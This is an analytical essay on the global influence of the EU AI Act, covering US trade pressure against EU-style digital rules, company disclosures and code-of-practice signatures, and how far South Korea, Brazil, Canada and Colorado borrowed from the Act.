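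In December 2025, the USTR warned that it would treat other countries "that pursue an EU-style strategy" in the same way as the EU, according to *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025). This threatened the de jure effect, because a government considering copying an EU law now had to weigh the convenience of a ready-made text against the risk of American tariffs.

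*The New Containment Doctrine*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US government has used trade deals to try to stop the EU's rules from spreading, because it could not get the EU to withdraw them. Partner countries promise not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact", and to avoid other measures that discriminate against American digital services. In exchange, they get lower tariffs. Argentina, El Salvador, Guatemala, Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia signed binding versions, but none had taken effect when CSIS wrote in 2026.

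Because of the words "in fact", a size threshold that applies to every company might still break the promise if nearly all the companies above it are American. CSIS therefore sees copies of the DMA as the main target, although the clauses mention neither the DMA nor AI law. A country that copied the AI Act's duties for hiring and credit-scoring systems could defend them fairly easily, because its own companies would have to follow them too. Special duties for the largest models would be harder to defend.

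Malaysia and Cambodia made two further promises that could affect AI rules, according to Giardini. They will not make companies hand over source code as a condition of doing business, though regulators may still demand it in a specific investigation. They will also consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement would jeopardise essential American interests.

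US pressure has had less effect on larger economies. The USTR opened a Section 301 investigation of Brazil in July 2025, covering digital trade among other subjects. Two months later, Brazil's government sent its congress a bill modelled partly on the DMA, and it had not withdrawn the bill when CSIS wrote. By July 2026, the USTR was holding hearings on its proposed response. *Public Hearing on Proposed Responsive Action in the Section 301 Investigation* (2026) lists subjects ranging from electronic payments to ethanol and illegal deforestation, but not AI law.

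### What changed in those countries

Giardini looked for effects beyond the deals. He used a global database of digital policy developments to compare the eight months before Trump's February 2025 memorandum with the eight months after it. The total fell only about 4%, from 2,428 entries to 2,328, but entries on some subjects fell much more, as the table shows.

| Subject | Promises in trade deals | Domestic changes |
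|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes | Seven deals rule them out, some only if they discriminate | Developments fell by more than half; Canada and India removed taxes and Pakistan suspended one |
| Limits on sending data abroad | Eight deals support free data flows | Restrictions fell by about a quarter, binding ones more than guidance |
| Competition rules for platforms | South Korea promised no "unnecessary barriers" for US companies | The EU reportedly delayed fines; China reportedly dropped a Google investigation |
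| AI law | Japan, South Korea and the UK agreed to advance "pro-innovation" policy | The UK reportedly delayed its AI bill |

The total changed little, so governments probably weren't just passing fewer digital measures of every kind. But Giardini does not claim that the memorandum caused the declines, and comparing two periods cannot rule out other causes. For taxes, individual cases strengthen the argument. Canada, for example, dropped its tax in June 2025 to keep negotiating with the United States.

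He calls the effect on AI law "limited". A promise to advance pro-innovation policy prohibits nothing specific, and his only domestic example is the British bill, which Velliet says the British government delayed to align itself with the Trump administration. The bill would have imposed security and intellectual property requirements on AI companies, and these seem to have little in common with the AI Act's rules for hiring, credit and medical devices. The delay is evidence that American pressure can hold back AI regulation, but it only weakly supports the claim that this pressure stopped a country from copying the EU.

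The Trump administration has targeted AI laws inside the United States more directly. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought American states more likely than the federal government to follow the EU. The administration supported a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. In December 2025, Trump instead signed an executive order authorising the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too restrictive and directing the Commerce Department to withhold federal funds from states that adopt them. Critics dispute the order's legality. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, while its officials pressed lawmakers in Utah and Ohio to abandon their bills. That month, 50 Republican state lawmakers signed an open letter of protest.

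## Whether companies and governments still follow the AI Act

American pressure has not stopped American companies from saying they follow the AI Act. The best data come from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a report by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and data company. It covers 2,972 companies, chosen mainly for their size and for the risk that AI poses to workers in their industry. The Foundation collected their annual reports, policies and web pages, then used a language model to extract only what each company explicitly disclosed about AI. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct their own entries.

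Only 13% of the companies said they followed any formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% named the AI Act, compared with 12% for the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and 10% for the international ISO/IEC standards. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports the Foundation's finding that 47% of the companies that named the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. The United States accounts for 35% of these foreign companies, more than any other country.

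These percentages work out to about 205 companies that name the Act, of which roughly 96 are outside the EU and 34 are American. At least three-quarters of the sample is outside the EU, so at most about 4% of non-EU companies name the Act, compared with at least 16% of EU companies. US IT companies are an exception, as one in five of those in the sample names it.

Mentioning the Act also proves little about a company's conduct. The Act binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so an American company that names it may only be describing its legal duties there. The data do not separate a company's European business from the rest, so they cannot show a de facto effect. Only 12.4% of the sample reported a policy of human oversight of AI systems, although this is one of the Act's main duties for high-risk AI. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess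 whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

The Foundation's report covers the project's first year, so it cannot show whether companies named the Act more or less often after the EU delayed it. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* takes the data as a sign that it is too early to dismiss EU influence, but adds that "influence is not the same as impact".

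### Who signed the code of practice

Signatures are stronger evidence than mentions, because they commit a company to specific practices. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and, for the most advanced models only, safety and security. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), it can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that refuses to sign can still comply with the Act, but has to prove it in some other way.

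Euronews reported that some 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Meta refused the whole code, saying that it set Europe "down the wrong path". TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach", and that no Chinese company had signed. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to take part.

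The large American companies that signed the EU's AI code have stayed through a year of American tariff threats. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies, plus xAI for the safety chapter. That is slightly fewer than the first count, but the list still included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed.

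It is less clear whether the signatories apply the code outside Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes two opposing predictions. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is easier to limit to one market than privacy compliance was. To follow the GDPR, companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed their data, which left them no reason to keep a weaker system for other markets. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to Europeans. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that signatories will follow the code worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market would be too expensive.

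Each prediction fits a different part of the code. A developer can easily send a description of its model to European regulators alone, but if it tests the model for dangerous abilities, the results apply wherever the model is used. Christoph makes a similar exception, saying that EU rules could affect the most advanced models everywhere if they came to require changes to the models themselves. Siegmann and Anderljung set much the same condition in their 2022 forecast.

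Even if developers did safety testing worldwide, that would not prove that the EU was the cause, because a 2025 California law also requires the largest developers to report risk assessments and safety measures. The two laws' categories of harm differ, so complying with one may not satisfy the other, but both give developers a reason to test.

Even in Europe, companies have been slow to comply with the Act's requirement that developers of large models disclose information about their training data. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that the open-source company Hugging Face had published detailed templates, while leading commercial developers gave only broad descriptions. Formal enforcement had not yet begun, so compliance may improve. Until it does, American users can't gain much from the rule, because the same companies barely follow it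 in Europe.

### Products changed for Europe alone

Some companies respond to EU rules by withholding a product from Europe or selling a reduced version there. The best-known AI cases involve EU laws other than the AI Act. Apple kept Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, blaming the Digital Markets Act. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in 2024, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts, and launched a more limited version the next year. These cases show that companies can treat Europe separately when they think a rule is too burdensome, but not that the AI Act has led any company to do so.

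The survey evidence has the same limitation. FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and British developers reported delayed launches and a third had removed features to comply with rules. The AI Act does not apply to purely British business, and its high-risk duties have not started, so many of these delays and removals must have other causes. Some may come from uncertainty about the Act. In another study the institute cites, nearly a third of European AI start-ups thought their systems were high-risk and 40% did not know, whereas the Commission's estimate for all systems was 5–15%.

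Because the high-risk duties were postponed, companies have not yet had to decide how to respond to them. This leaves untested Engler's forecast that sellers of made-to-order hiring tools would keep looser versions for other markets, and the shared forecast that medical devices would meet EU rules worldwide.

### What other governments borrowed

CEPA, a Washington think tank, reviewed AI policy in about a dozen countries and found few with a framework like the EU's. Peru had two AI laws that echoed the Act, though analysts doubted the country could enforce them. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had chosen lighter approaches.

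Even this short list overstates the number of imitators, because Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but this is not an example of the Brussels effect, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose treaty commits it to adopt EU single-market law.

Schwab and colleagues counted individual provisions instead of whole laws. They studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models, and read their laws, guidance, strategies and bills as of 30 July 2026. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. They also recorded where they confirmed that a jurisdiction had none.

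Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern what people do with AI as what a system can do, so regulators often have to wait for harm before they can act.

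CEPA's list is short despite this much wider activity because many governments now address the same subjects as the EU, but few impose comparable duties. The mapping also does not show how much of this overlap came from the EU. Schwab and colleagues trace the legal category of general-purpose AI to the AI Act, but the Act took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Because the mapping covers only general-purpose AI, it cannot show whether governments copied the EU's rules on AI in hiring or credit.

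Four laws and bills show how selective the borrowing has been.

| Place | Similar to the AI Act | Different from the AI Act | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Extra duties for "high-impact" systems; transparency rules | No bans like the EU's and no compulsory outside audit; fines of up to about €21,000 | Passed December 2024; took effect in 2026 |
| Brazil | Sorts AI by level of risk | More emphasis on individual rights; industry has weakened some high-risk rules | Senate approved the bill in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house |
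| Canada | A general AI law based on risk | Parliament never settled the details | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Colorado | Duties for developers and users of AI in areas such as employment | Aims mainly to prevent discrimination | Signed in 2024; postponed in August 2025 |

South Korea's law is the closest of the four to a finished general AI law like the EU's, but it leaves out most of what makes the Act strict. A developer of a high-impact system files a risk review with a ministry and can choose to seek outside certification. Officials check products mostly after they go on sale. The maximum fine is trivial for a large company, whereas the EU's can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

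The EU's influence is harder to trace in Colorado and Brazil. American lawyers have described Colorado's AI law as influenced by the EU, but Colorado adopted it shortly before the EU gave the AI Act final approval, so Colorado could only have borrowed from a draft. Brazil's congress was discussing an AI bill in February 2020, more than a year before the Commission proposed the Act, but the later bill took its framework from the EU.

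Another Washington think tank, the Center for Data Innovation (2026), claims that EU-style digital rules are still spreading, and lists the GDPR, the DSA, the DMA and "increasingly" the AI Act as global reference points. It considers this a burden on poorer countries and thinks they should write flexible rules suited to their own needs. *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence?* (2025), by contrast, finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. The disagreement partly depends on what counts as influence. South Korea, for example, referred to European ideas, but a company that complies with South Korean law could still be far from complying with the EU's.

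### What stalled before November 2025

Most of the setbacks elsewhere came before the Commission proposed the EU's delay in November 2025, so the delay is unlikely to have caused them. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. South Korea also chose its lighter law before he returned. Colorado's legislature postponed its law in August 2025. Federal pressure is a more plausible influence there, because the Trump administration had already supported a ban on state AI laws.

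At least one government passed a risk-based AI law after the EU had begun to retreat. Vietnam's National Assembly did so in December 2025, weeks after the Commission's proposal. Schwab and colleagues also report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting duties for AI providers that are among the most demanding in their sample.

CEPA attributes the lack of imitators to causes unrelated to the omnibus. The Act is so complicated that even EU lawyers struggle with it. It came before international work on AI at the G7 and the OECD had settled, and it makes companies pay for checks before they have sold anything. Many governments also expect AI to do more good than harm, whereas almost all already agreed that privacy needed protection when the GDPR appeared.

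The delay could still damage the Act's influence. In *Mid-Spring Self-Promotion* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, Marco Almada, a legal scholar who studies how EU technology law spreads, notes that lawmakers abroad have sometimes used EU law as proof that regulation is possible, without copying its text. They could argue that companies able to comply with detailed rules in Europe can also comply elsewhere. Almada expects opponents to reply that Europe tried regulation and regretted it, even though the strictest rules had not yet applied.

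None of the four cases in the table confirms this prediction about political debate. Canada, South Korea and Colorado made the decisions described above before anyone could use the argument. Brazil would be a better test, because its senators approved their bill about a year before the EU's retreat. If the lower house weakened the bill after that retreat, its debates might show whether the EU's example was one reason. The US has clearer means of influence in the trade deals that restrict partner countries' digital rules and in direct lobbying, which may have helped to delay the British AI bill.

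### Why the Act is hard to copy

Even before the omnibus and Trump's second term, Almada (2025) doubted that the Act would become a global model. Almada's draft *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, dated 6 January 2025, traces the problem to the EU's limited powers. Member states have given the EU wide powers over the single market but much narrower ones over fundamental rights. The EU therefore wrote its AI law largely as a product safety law, which lets it rely on standards bodies and product regulators with decades of experience.

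A country that copies the text does not get those institutions. It may lack the engineers and lawyers to judge whether a hiring system's data are good enough, or the standards companies would use to prove it. The EU has not finished those standards either, which was one of its reasons for the delay. A country with full power to legislate on rights also has less reason to treat AI as a product. Brazil's bill, for example, gives individuals more rights than the AI Act does.

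Almada's second objection is that the Act reflects bargains between European politicians. They decided which uses counted as high-risk by political judgement, without a consistent method. Late in the negotiations, they added separate rules for general-purpose models as a compromise with governments, notably France and Germany, that wanted to protect local developers. Parliaments elsewhere have no reason to reproduce those bargains. The published version (Almada, 2026, in *The EU AI Act in a global perspective*) concludes that for most countries, copying the Act might be neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with local concerns.

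He does not rule out other kinds of influence. Countries with little expertise might copy the EU's rules to benefit from its enforcement work, and companies might use European technical standards to interpret other countries' laws. Both depend on the EU finishing the standards and enforcing the Act. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, adds that companies may lobby against EU-style laws abroad if they can sell a separate version there. Usually, companies that already follow EU rules worldwide (the de facto effect) have a reason to lobby for similar laws in other countries (the de jure effect).

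In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, the political scientist Ben Crum (2025) argues that the Brussels effect is the wrong standard for judging the Act. He prefers experimentalist governance, a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, several governments face the same problem, and none knows the best solution or sets the rules for the others. Each tries its own approach, watches what happens elsewhere and copies what seems to work.

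Crum argues that AI fits this description better than privacy did. Privacy law could build on established rights, whereas nobody knows what all the risks of AI will be. Companies may also want some regulation, because it helps customers trust a product whose safety they cannot judge. He also doubts that a few giant companies will dominate AI as they dominate online platforms. Without such dominance, the EU would be less able to change the whole industry by regulating its leaders. The Act itself is mostly procedural and leaves much for regulators to work out later.

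Crum's theory would predict South Korea's selective borrowing, but the omnibus fits it less well. Experimentalists revise rules in response to experience, whereas the EU delayed its high-risk duties before anyone had experience of them. Other governments can learn from the delay that the rules were hard to prepare for, but they don't yet know whether the rules prevent discrimination in hiring or make medical AI safer, which they would most want to know when deciding whether to copy them.

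Bradford was more hopeful, arguing in August 2025 that America's withdrawal from AI regulation gave Europe an opening to lead. The EU's code of practice offers some support for her argument, since most leading US developers have signed it and stayed with it, even though the United States has no general federal AI law. Governments have been less willing to follow the EU, and most of those in CEPA's review preferred lighter rules of their own. Three months after Bradford wrote, the Commission proposed postponing the part of the Act that those governments would have had most reason to copy.
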